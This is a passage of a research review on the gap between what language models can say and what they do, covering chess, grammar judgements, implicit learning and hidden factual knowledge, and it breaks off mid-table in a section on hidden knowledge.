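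Some newer models play worse than older ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting is rated 501, more than 1,100 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that is still the top model on ChessBenchLLM among those that do not reason before answering. But a given model usually makes illegal moves less often when it reasons more. With minimal reasoning, 91.9% of GPT-5's moves were legal. With medium reasoning, all of its moves were legal over 22 games.

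### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Outside chess, researchers have more directly measured the gap between stating a rule and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and it recognised this when asked about the result.

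Their theory begins with why exams work on people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a keystone if it is a smallest set such that, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

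if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly has understood the concept. A model might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly while its interpretation, f, still differs from the correct one, f*. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

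Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples of the concept, produce its own examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also got about 27% of the classifications wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

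These failure rates are high for someone who has just given the right definition, but it is less clear that they show a misunderstanding of the concept. A student can define a dominant strategy and still make a mistake when constructing a three-player game that has one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these errors, but they support this with examples of the errors and did not give people the same test. When a model had classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept, its later answers were only modestly better than after a correct definition alone. This does suggest that the models' errors are less orderly than those caused by a human misunderstanding.

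Another test measured how often the models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2%. In a further test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and then graded its answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the scale where 1 means guessing.

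Mancoridis and colleagues call the second figure a lower bound on potemkins because either the answer or the grade must show a misunderstanding. Their own example makes this doubtful. Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it. The error could be a slip in counting generations rather than a misunderstanding of what third cousins are.

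GPT-4o could define the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own poem did not follow it, but could not follow it while writing. This is awkward for both sides. Slatton saw something similar outside conversation, when gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct blundered in chess and then predicted the move that punished the blunder. In both cases the model judged a finished result better than it had produced one, so the gap is not always between what a model says and what it does.

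### The right reason and the wrong action

Defining a concept and applying it are separate tasks, and one may be harder for a model than the other. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by having the model give its reasoning and its action in the same answer. They tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

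The task is a multi-armed bandit. The model has 50 turns to collect as much reward as it can by pressing coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own unknown average. At each turn the prompt lists the buttons pressed so far and the rewards they gave, and the model must write a short line of thought and then choose a button. Always pressing the best button so far is a poor strategy, since a better one may still be untried. Good methods add a bonus to each button's average reward so far, and this bonus shrinks as the button is tried more often.

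Schmied and colleagues found that 87% of the models' rationales were correct. Yet even when the rationale was correct, the model took the greedy action 64% of the time, pressing the button that had given the best rewards so far. The greedy action is sometimes the right one, so this need not be an error rate, but it meant that the models explored little. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them on average and the smallest tried 40%. Written reasoning did help, even though the models often failed to act on it. Without it, none of them tried more than about a quarter of the buttons.

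A change of format cannot explain this gap, because the action comes directly after the reasoning that contradicts it. The experiments suggest that the smallest model instead copies the action it sees most often. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repetitions of one button, that model pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. They attribute this to pre-training, which rewards a model for continuing patterns. The largest model pressed the most frequent button only 14% of the time but was still greedy.

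People who believe models have hidden skill say that a model plays best when it has a familiar record to continue. In these experiments, continuing the record does harm because the model repeats the mistakes in it. This does not contradict the chess results, since a record of games between strong players is worth imitating, unlike a list of random button presses. Schmied and colleagues then trained the models further on reasoning the models had written, with rewards for good outcomes, and the gap narrowed. They used small and medium-sized models, so the 64% figure may not apply to larger ones.

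### Whether good play is recall

Sceptics usually explain the games in which models play well as recall. On this view, a model has stored so much chess that it can follow old games, or games very like them, for many moves, but it has no skill beyond them. The LessWrong player tried a bizarre opening in 2023 to rule this out, but that was only one game.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) examined the charge in *Trapped in the Past?* with 1,500 positions, sorted by how likely they are to have appeared in a model's training data. They estimated this from a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million master games played since 1952, because nobody outside OpenAI can search the training data of its GPT models. The familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in the database and mostly arise a few moves into a common opening. For less familiar positions, they played ten random legal moves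 from the start and kept only positions absent from the database. The pieces and pawns in these are still arranged much as they are in ordinary games. For the least familiar, they placed ten pieces a side at random, keeping only valid positions.

Each model received a position as a FEN and had to name the strongest move. Stockfish then measured the centipawn loss,

loss = max(0, evaluation before the move − evaluation after the move),

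in hundredths of a pawn, from the mover's side. A loss below 10 means a move about as good as the engine's, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

GPT-3.5 chose a legal move in 25% of the positions, GPT-4o in 58%, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, in 66%. Their average losses were 808, 540 and 464, respectively. Pleiss and colleagues describe these steps as improvements of 49.5% and 16.6%, but they divide by the later figure each time. Dividing by the earlier figure, as is usual, gives reductions of 33% and 14%. Progress slowed by either measure, though they warn that two steps are weak evidence of a trend.

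All three models played worse as the positions became less familiar. Averaged over the models, the loss was nearly five times as high after random opening moves as in familiar positions, and nearly eight times as high in the scattered ones. Illegal moves caused much of this, so Pleiss and colleagues repeated the analysis with legal moves only and compared the models with a program that picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns a move, about a quarter of what the random program lost. In the scattered positions, no model did better than the random program.

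This is the best evidence for the recall view, and Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models have learned surface-level rules of thumb instead of an accurate picture of chess. But the comparison with random moves uses GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. They also ran GPT-5 at moderate reasoning, and the following losses, which include illegal moves, can be calculated from the averages and percentages they report.

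| Positions | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | about 51 | 12 | 77% |
| After ten random moves | about 470 | about 70 | 85% |
| Scattered pieces | about 870 | 299 | 66% |

Reasoning gave the largest proportional improvement in positions that look like normal chess but are missing from the database. If it mainly helped GPT-5 find the right stored game, as Pleiss and colleagues suggest, it should have helped most in the familiar positions. GPT-5 may have been recalling similar positions instead of identical ones, but human players do this too, and it is different from copying stored games.

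Pleiss and colleagues also argue that each token of reasoning helps less as positions become stranger. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens for a familiar position and about 17,000 for a scattered one, and the percentage gain per token fell by almost 90%. This result depends on measuring the gain in percentages. In centipawns, a thousand tokens reduced losses by about 12 in familiar positions and about 34 in scattered ones, where losses were larger to begin with and avoiding one illegal move can prevent a loss of hundreds.

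An average loss of 299 is still terrible, but Pleiss and colleagues read too much into it when they say it amounts to a losing mistake on every move. The standard deviation was 428 and each illegal move added 1,000, so the average fits a mixture of reasonable moves and disasters. Scattered positions are less familiar than ordinary ones, but they are also likely to have exposed kings and pieces under attack, which leaves more ways to lose something immediately. Comparing the models with random play only partly corrects for this.

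A test can use new positions without placing the pieces at random. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 positions that software generated with the help of a chess engine. None appears in any other source, and each has one best move. A model cannot have stored the answers, so solving the puzzles is evidence against simple recall. Failing them would be more informative than failing on randomly placed pieces.

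### The board inside Chess-GPT

The recall view and Marcus's argument both assume that learning to predict text does not teach a model to track the board. Marcus accepts one solid exception, a model that learned the simpler board game Othello, and wrote in 2025 that he knew of none in more complicated games. Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) had already reported one for chess.

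Karvonen trained Chess-GPT, a small model with about 50 million parameters, on millions of move lists. Its only task was to predict the next character. It never saw a board or a statement of the rules, yet it learned to make legal moves almost every time.

Karvonen used linear probes to test whether Chess-GPT kept track of the pieces. At any point in a game, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. For each square, a probe computes 13 weighted sums of these numbers, one for "empty" and one for each of the six kinds of piece in each colour, and picks the option with the highest sum. Karvonen fitted the weights on some games and tested them on others. A probe this simple cannot replay a game, so if it identifies the right piece, the model must already have computed most of the answer.

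The probes were right for 99.2% of squares. A board has 64 squares, so the expected number of errors is

64 × (1 − 0.992) = 0.512,

or about one wrong square for every two boards. If the errors were independent, the whole board would be right with probability 0.992⁶⁴, about 60%. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to bunch together in long or messy games. The figure per square also flatters the probes somewhat, since at least half of the squares are always empty. Even so, it is far better than the board that GPT-4 drew.

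A probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Karvonen tested whether it does by subtracting from the model's activity the pattern that marked a particular piece on a particular square. This in effect took the piece off the model's internal board while the move list stayed the same. A model that only followed common sequences of moves would be expected to play as before, but Chess-GPT mostly chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

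He also found a pattern that tracked the strength of the players, and adding it raised Chess-GPT's win rate by up to 2.6 times. It helped most in games that began with random moves, so some of the model's weakness in those games came from imitating weak players. Carlini had suspected the same of a much larger model. Imitation could also have weakened play in the positions that Pleiss and colleagues made with random moves, but less so, because their prompt showed no earlier moves and asked for the strongest move.

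Chess-GPT's board meets some parts of Marcus's definition of a world model but not others. The model updates the board as the game goes on and uses it to choose moves. But the board is not perfectly reliable, and nobody can point to a separate data structure that holds it, as one can in a conventional chess program. Marcus says he means something closer to a physics engine, though he concedes that a broad enough definition could include almost any model. Karvonen's result does refute the claim that a model trained to predict chess text learns only common continuations.

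The Chess-GPT result does not show that ChatGPT or GPT-5 keeps an internal board. Chess-GPT was trained only on chess games, so it could improve its predictions only by learning more about chess. Chess is a tiny part of a general model's training data, so tracking the pieces improves its predictions very little overall. General models are far larger, which may make up for this. But a model that tracks the board when it continues a list of moves may not do so when someone describes the game in conversation. Outsiders cannot check this in OpenAI's commercial models, because probing requires access to a model's internal activity.

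Chess-GPT also cannot state a rule, because it writes only game records. It therefore cannot show whether a model that has both an internal board and the rules in words can connect the two. An open general model could. Researchers could fit probes to its internal activity during games and check them when it jumps a queen over a knight. If the probe finds the knight on its square, the model had tracked the position but failed to apply the rule. If the probe finds the square empty, the model had lost track of the knight, and the illegal move is little evidence of whether it understood how queens move.

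## The case that the gap lies in the test

Supporters of the third view think much of the gap comes from the tests. If someone asks a chat model whether Black's knight can go to d7, the model has to interpret the question, apply it to a game that may appear many lines earlier and give the answer in the requested form. If the move is illegal, the model can fail at any of these steps and still give Nd7 almost no probability when it continues the game. In that case, its wrong answer is weak evidence about its chess ability.

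Chess experiments rarely show whether the gap lies in the test, because few of them collect both a model's moves and its answers for the same positions. Grammar is easier to study this way, because a linguist can measure the probability a model gives to a sentence and then ask the model whether it is grammatical.

### Measuring a sentence and asking about it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made this comparison with six models. One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can read the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" as the next word, or put the same words in a prompt that asks "What word is most likely to come next?" and see which verb is more probable as the model's answer. Hu and Levy call the second method metalinguistic prompting because it asks for a judgement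 about language.

The example is a good test of grammar. A model that had learned only which words tend to appear next to each other would prefer "is" after the singular "cabinet". A preference for "are" suggests that the model has connected the verb with "keys".

Hu and Levy used four tasks:

| Task | Material | Direct measure | What the prompts ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word prediction | 606 sentences without their last word | Log probability of the real last word | Which word is most likely to come next |
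| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Whether the plausible word is more probable | Which of the two words is more likely |
| Sentence judgement | 735 pairs, such as "Every child has/have studied" | Whether the grammatical sentence is more probable | Whether each sentence, shown alone, is good English |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which of the two sentences is better |

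For a pair of sentences, the direct measure counts the model as correct if

log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence).

The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature under test. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, but these are nearly equal in a minimal pair, so their effects mostly cancel out.

The prompts came in three versions, each less like the direct measure than the one before. In the word tasks, the first and simplest version put the question before the unfinished sentence, so the model could answer just by continuing the sentence. The second added an instruction ("You are a helpful writing assistant"). The third put the question after the sentence, so the model had to refer back to the sentence. None of the prompts included worked examples.

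Three of the models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The others were OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In Acher's experiments, text-davinci-003 made an illegal move in nearly all of its chess games against Stockfish.

The direct measure nearly always gave the best results. The answers correlated more weakly with the probabilities as the task and the prompt moved further from plain prediction. Showing both sentences at once helped every model that performed above chance, but it did not close the gap on the English pairs.

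Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule. They relate this to linguists' distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a model's errors reflect its competence because, unlike a person, it cannot use more time to correct them. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance in its answers to prompts. They also point out that examples in the prompt, or written reasoning, can correct a model's errors.

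A model that reports its predictions perfectly could still show some mismatch in the word-prediction task. Suppose it gives "are" a probability of 0.4 as the next word and every other word a lower probability. It should then answer "What word is most likely to come next?" with "are" every time, so the probability of "are" would be 0.4 when the model continues the sentence and 1 when it answers the question. Hu and Levy, however, say that an ideal model would give the same probabilities in both cases. This problem does not affect the tasks with pairs, where only the order of the two probabilities counts.

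The direct measure can also underestimate a model. In a preliminary test of text-davinci-003 on pairs of Mandarin sentences, comparing probabilities gave an accuracy of 0.6, while prompts that showed both sentences gave 0.8. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English does badly when a Chinese sentence appears with no text before it, and that the Chinese text in the prompt helped.

Applying the direct measure to chess became harder in 2023. OpenAI stopped letting users obtain arbitrary token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model behind much of the early chess evidence, so outsiders could no longer choose two moves and compare the probabilities the model assigned to them.

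### How one pair can pass and fail

Suppose a model produces the following figures for one of Hu and Levy's pairs. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Sentence | String probability | Log probability | Probability of answering "Yes" | Probability of answering "No" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every child has studied. | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | −23.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Every child have studied. | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | −28.8 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

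The grammatical sentence is 200 times as probable as the other, so the model passes the direct test. When the prompt asks whether each sentence is good English, the model prefers "Yes" both times. Hu and Levy score such answers by averaging the share of good sentences the model accepts and the share of bad sentences it rejects. Here that gives

(1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5,

which is no better than guessing.

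The answers still contain some information about grammar, because the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.70 to 0.60 when the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Researchers can also score the answers by comparing the probability of getting both right with the probability of getting both wrong. The first is 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245 and the second is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, so the model passes under this rule, which doesn't penalize its general tendency to say "Yes". Part of the gap between probabilities and answers can therefore come from how researchers score the answers.

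### Why the gap shrinks in larger models

Research on children faces a similar problem. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it but cannot yet name anything themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would affect weak models more than strong ones, just as they affect younger children more than older ones.

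Hu and Frank tested 13 completion models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared the probabilities the models assigned with the models' answers to questions. For digit-pattern analogies and trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong, they compared how the models did when choosing between given answers with how they did when producing their own.

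They measured most of the gaps in log odds. If a model's accuracy is a on the less demanding test and b on the more demanding one, the gap is

log(a / (1 − a)) − log(b / (1 − b)).

Unlike a difference in log odds, a difference in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, even if the demands matter as much as before.

In all four areas, the gap tended to be smaller in larger models, and the effect was statistically significant in all but the trick questions. In the Pythia family, however, the gap hardly changed with size in three of the areas. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. Its word predictions reached a high level early by the direct measure, while its answers to questions about the next word kept improving for much longer.

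These results support the third view because the prediction could have failed. Without such a prediction, anyone could blame a wrong answer on task demands rather than missing knowledge. However, Hu and Frank did not show which demands the smaller models failed to meet, and they describe their idea of task demands as informal. Since these models had no training in answering questions, the larger ones may mainly have been better at recognising that a question calls for an answer.

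If chess follows the same pattern, models' descriptions of the board should catch up with their moves as the models improve. Testing this would require comparing moves and descriptions across several sizes of the same model, which none of the chess studies above did.

### The dispute over grammar judgements

Two research groups published opposite conclusions in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about some of the same models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times about each, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

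Text-davinci-002 was right 59.0% of the time, text-davinci-003 55.6% and ChatGPT 57.0%, where guessing would give 50%. About three quarters of the answers were "yes", and the models often changed their answer when a sentence came up again. Eighty native speakers of English did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and were more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not judge grammar as people do and that nobody should yet adopt them as theories of human language.

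Text-davinci-003 answered "yes" 89.1% of the time. Given its accuracy, it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. It was slightly sensitive to grammar, but its strong tendency to answer "yes" hid most of this sensitivity, as in the invented example.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, compared the probabilities that models assigned to paired sentences differing only in the grammatical feature at issue. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 now scored at or near the maximum on seven of the eight features. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in "The cake that the baker who the hotel had hired made was delicious". People also did badly on these sentences, with an accuracy of 47.1%. Across the test, people were more likely to accept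 a sentence the higher its probability was relative to its partner's.

Hu and colleagues also challenged the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had counted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted them. Some participants also accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which the key marked as an error.

The participants had pressed one of two keys, whereas the models could answer in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the participants' exact wording, which asked for C or N, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the participants, even by the original answer key. The two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, stayed near chance on this question but were nearly perfect by the other measure, the sharpest contrast among the models.

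Dentella and colleagues did not accept this defence of the models. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the new method replaced judgements of single sentences with comparisons between two. The people had seen one sentence at a time and decided whether it was grammatical.

In a longer article, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) then judged the probabilities by the human standard. They looked for a cut-off that would separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones by probability alone. The best cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the models' accuracy when asked. The same analysis of the 13 models that Hu and Frank had tested gave accuracies from 55% to 61%.

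The obvious defence is that applying a single cut-off to probabilities is unfair. Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, so a long grammatical sentence can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Leivada and colleagues got slightly worse results when they averaged over the number of words. Rare words and unusual subjects would still lower the probability of a grammatical sentence, and minimal pairs control for these. Leivada and colleagues reply that people don't need this help, so a model that needs it differs from a person.

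Each side is right about a different question. The pairs show that text-davinci-003 had learned to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical versions of a sentence, but its answers show that it could not use this ability to judge sentences as people do. Leivada and colleagues suggest that the model may prefer well-formed sentences only because they are more common in its training data. But if a model has seen neither sentence of a pair and still prefers the grammatical one, it must have generalised from sentences it has seen.

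A forced choice between the two sentences of each pair would have matched the probability test most closely, but neither side gave the models one. Hu and Levy had done this with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on their own pairs. The models did better than when they judged sentences one at a time, but not as well as their probabilities. So judging single sentences instead of comparing two explains part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from having to answer a question.

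### When answers beat probabilities

Newer models complicate the idea that probabilities show knowledge and answers only obscure it. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on a feature of English that depends on stress. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd, although it would be fine in reply to a different question.

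Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold, italics and underlining. He compared string probabilities with answers to two kinds of question. For the forced-choice question, he presented both sentences and asked which was better in the context. For the yes/no question, he presented one sentence and asked whether it was acceptable.

The probabilities beat chance in every model. In the smaller models they also beat the questions, as in earlier studies. But in some of the larger models the forced choice did better than the probabilities, by a wide margin for Gemma 4. The best result, 95.3%, came from asking the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to choose.

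The wording of the question also mattered. Pasternak used two versions of the forced-choice question, and in two of the three larger Gemma models only one version did significantly better than the probabilities. The yes/no questions did poorly throughout. A general tendency to say "yes" cannot explain their poor results, because he scored them by the rule that lets the model pass in the invented example.

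His explanation is that models rarely put a word in bold or capitals when nothing earlier in the text is marked that way. Both sentences in a pair are therefore improbable, and the small difference due to meaning is hard to detect. A forced-choice question already contains the marking, so it does not matter that the model would be unlikely to write it. Showing the two sentences side by side also makes clear what the question is about.

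Pasternak's explanation works only if the marking adds noise as well as lowering both probabilities, since each sentence in a pair contains the same kind of marking and an equal reduction would cancel out. Noise could arise, for example, because some words are more likely than others to appear in bold. He tested the explanation by replacing the usual markings with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday", which a model would be even less likely to write. As he predicted, accuracy fell more for the probabilities than for the forced choice. The forced choice significantly beat the probabilities in twelve combinations of model and wording, up from five with the usual markings. The probabilities still beat chance in every model, so the models had learned something about stress that did not depend on familiar markings.

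Pasternak compares the two measures to production and comprehension in people. String probabilities test how a model produces a sentence, while a question tests how it interprets a sentence it is given, and the model may not use the same knowledge for both. Song and colleagues had found no sign that models use their own probabilities when judging grammar. Pasternak argues that these judgements could still reveal a model's command of language, because they may draw on the knowledge it uses to interpret text, which is as much a part of that command as the knowledge it uses to produce text, rather than on memorised facts about grammar.

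Hu and Levy locate competence in the probabilities and treat answers as a less reliable guide to it, whereas Pasternak gives both measures equal standing. His results favour his view, because if answers were only an imperfect reflection of the probabilities, they should not be more accurate than the probabilities. The distinction also fits the case of GPT-4o, which failed to write rhyming lines but recognised that they did not rhyme.

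### The standard from human research

Psychologists had long argued about people who could do things they could not explain. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the relationship between task performance and associated verbalizable knowledge*, asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. They chose the number of workers for each period and tried to reach a target output. The simulation followed a rule that they did not see:

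new output = 2 × workers − previous output + r,

where output is in thousands of tons, workers are in hundreds and r is −1, 0 or 1 at random. The previous output makes the factory hard to understand. Ignoring r, someone who starts at 6,000 tons and keeps 900 workers will see output jump to 12,000, fall back to 6,000 and jump again.

Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Both views about chess therefore have a parallel in human behaviour.

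In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) argued that such results do not by themselves show that people use knowledge they cannot report. One of their two conditions, the information criterion, is that the verbal questions must test for the information people actually used in the task. Someone could run the sugar factory by remembering which number of workers had succeeded in similar situations. That person could not report the general rule because they had never learned it.

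Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion requires the verbal test to detect the relevant information as well as the performance test does. People asked to explain their choices in their own words may leave out anything they are unsure of, even if they could pick the right answer from a list. Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had convincingly demonstrated unconscious learning in the areas they reviewed, though other psychologists disagreed.

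Both criteria apply to language models without any assumption about consciousness. In the dispute over grammar judgements, the question was a less sensitive test than the probability comparison because it showed the model one sentence instead of two. Pasternak's forced-choice test comes closer to meeting the sensitivity criterion.

### Artificial languages

A classic way to study unreported knowledge in people is to show them sentences from an invented language, test what they learned, and then ask what they noticed. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran experiments of this kind on GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

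In one experiment, the models read short passages containing nine invented nouns. In the first version, five of the nouns took the plural ending "-ka" and the rest took irregular endings. In the second, only three took "-ka". The models then supplied plurals for six new nouns. O3-mini used "-ka" 76% of the time in the first version and 57% in the second, close to what adults had done in the original study. GPT-4o used it 42% and 5% of the time.

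Ma and Xu then asked the models how they had chosen and what patterns they had observed. O3-mini identified "-ka" as the regular ending in 17 of its 30 runs. GPT-4o noticed some regular pattern in eight of its 30 runs but never correctly identified the ending, although in the first version it had used "-ka" for about four in ten of the new nouns. This looks like knowledge that it used but did not report. However, the test gave GPT-4o a noun and a gap to fill, while the question about its choices was open-ended. Asking it to choose the usual ending from a list would have been a more sensitive test of what it could report.

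Another experiment used sentences made of two phrases, each with a short marker word and a longer word, such as "alt deech". Each marker went only with certain longer words. After reading 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 new or repeated ones, half of them incorrect. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, including those in which a marker came before the wrong kind of word. Afterwards, it could not say which markers went with which words, or fix sentences with that kind of mistake.

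Ma and Xu say that what GPT-4o could explain mirrored its judgements, but this is hard to reconcile with its rejection of every wrong pairing. The information criterion suggests a simpler explanation. In the version with two markers, each longer word could follow only one of them, so the training sentences already contained every correct phrase. GPT-4o could have rejected the wrong pairings because it had not seen them. It would then have had no general rule to report, and questions about the rule would have been about information it had not used.

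O3-mini rejected nearly every sentence and said it was comparing them with the examples it had read. Yet when Ma and Xu asked it to correct mistakes, it succeeded almost every time by referring to those examples. Asking for corrections was the more sensitive test in this case. The model had enough information to tell a good sentence from a bad one, but its judgements showed little of this because it treated almost anything unfamiliar as an error.

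### What a fair chess test would need

The two criteria do not apply when a model plays better from a bare game record than in a chat, since the model has to produce moves in both tests. Such results directly support the third view because they show that the form of a request can change how well a model plays.

The comparison between GPT-4's moves and its drawing of the board meets neither criterion. The drawing required far more information than a legal move does, and GPT-4 had only one attempt at it. GPT-4's false statement that material was level has a similar problem, since a player can move legally without counting the pieces.

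The case against the models has the same weakness. Sceptics often compare easy questions with hard moves, which is the reverse of the comparison that believers in hidden skill make. ChatGPT needed only a general rule to tell Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but to obey the rule in a game it also had to know where the knight was, so the verbal question was the easier test.

Chess allows something close to a minimal pair. Black's knight cannot go to d7 after "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", because a pawn stands there, but it can after "1. e4 d6 2. Nf3", because the pawn has moved. A researcher could compare the probability a model assigns to Nd7 in the two games. Because the move is the same in both, this would reduce the problem that a move can be improbable just because people seldom play it.

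In the matching verbal test, the model would see both games and say in which one Black can play Nd7, with the order of the games reversed half the time. Both tests would then require the same fact and the same kind of comparison. The tests would need many pairs from unfamiliar positions, because a model could have learned from game records that Nd7 follows one of these openings and not the other.

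Even a well-matched question might ask for information that the model did not use when it moved. With an open model, researchers could check this by altering its internal record of the board, as Karvonen did with Chess-GPT. Suppose they removed the pawn on d7 from that record and Nd7 became more probable, but the model still said that the pawn blocked the knight. Its moves would then depend on information that did not affect its answers, and the form of the question would be a much less likely explanation for the gap.

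## Whether an unrecalled fact is missing or out of reach

When a model fails a fair test of what it can report, it may lack the information, or it may have stored the information but be unable to produce it in answer to that question. These two cases are simplest to tell apart with facts, because naming a singer's record label takes one piece of information, whereas saying where a knight stands also requires replaying the game.

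Suppose a model cannot say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. The model's training data may never have mentioned the gig, in which case only more training will help. But the same model may answer correctly when someone asks where Oasis played their first gig. In that case it has the fact in some form, and a different question or more computation may help it recall the answer.

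Researchers have distinguished stored facts from recalled ones in different ways. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look inside the model with a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use only the model's answers. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give the model the start of the right answer and let it finish.

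| Study | Evidence that a fact is stored | Evidence that the model recalls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gekhman and colleagues | A probe scores right answers above wrong ones | The model's output probabilities do the same |
| Calderon and colleagues | The model supplies the fact after reading the text that precedes it in Wikipedia | The model answers four questions about it |
| Sok and colleagues | The model finishes the answer from its first token, which they treat as suggestive only | The model answers without help |

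These measures can disagree about the same fact. The probe only has to pick out a right answer from a list of candidates, while Calderon and colleagues require the model to write the answer, though with a passage to help. If a model answers one wording of a question but not another, *Inside-Out*, which uses a single wording, counts the fact as recalled, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* does not. The percentages from the three studies are therefore not comparable.

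### Ranking answers the model does not give

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. They pair every right answer to a question with every wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method.

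One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for two right answers and three wrong ones from Google's Gemma 2 9B. It omits a fourth wrong answer that all three methods ranked at or near the bottom.

| Answer | Right? | String probability | Probability of "correct" when the model checks the answer | Probe score |
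| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |

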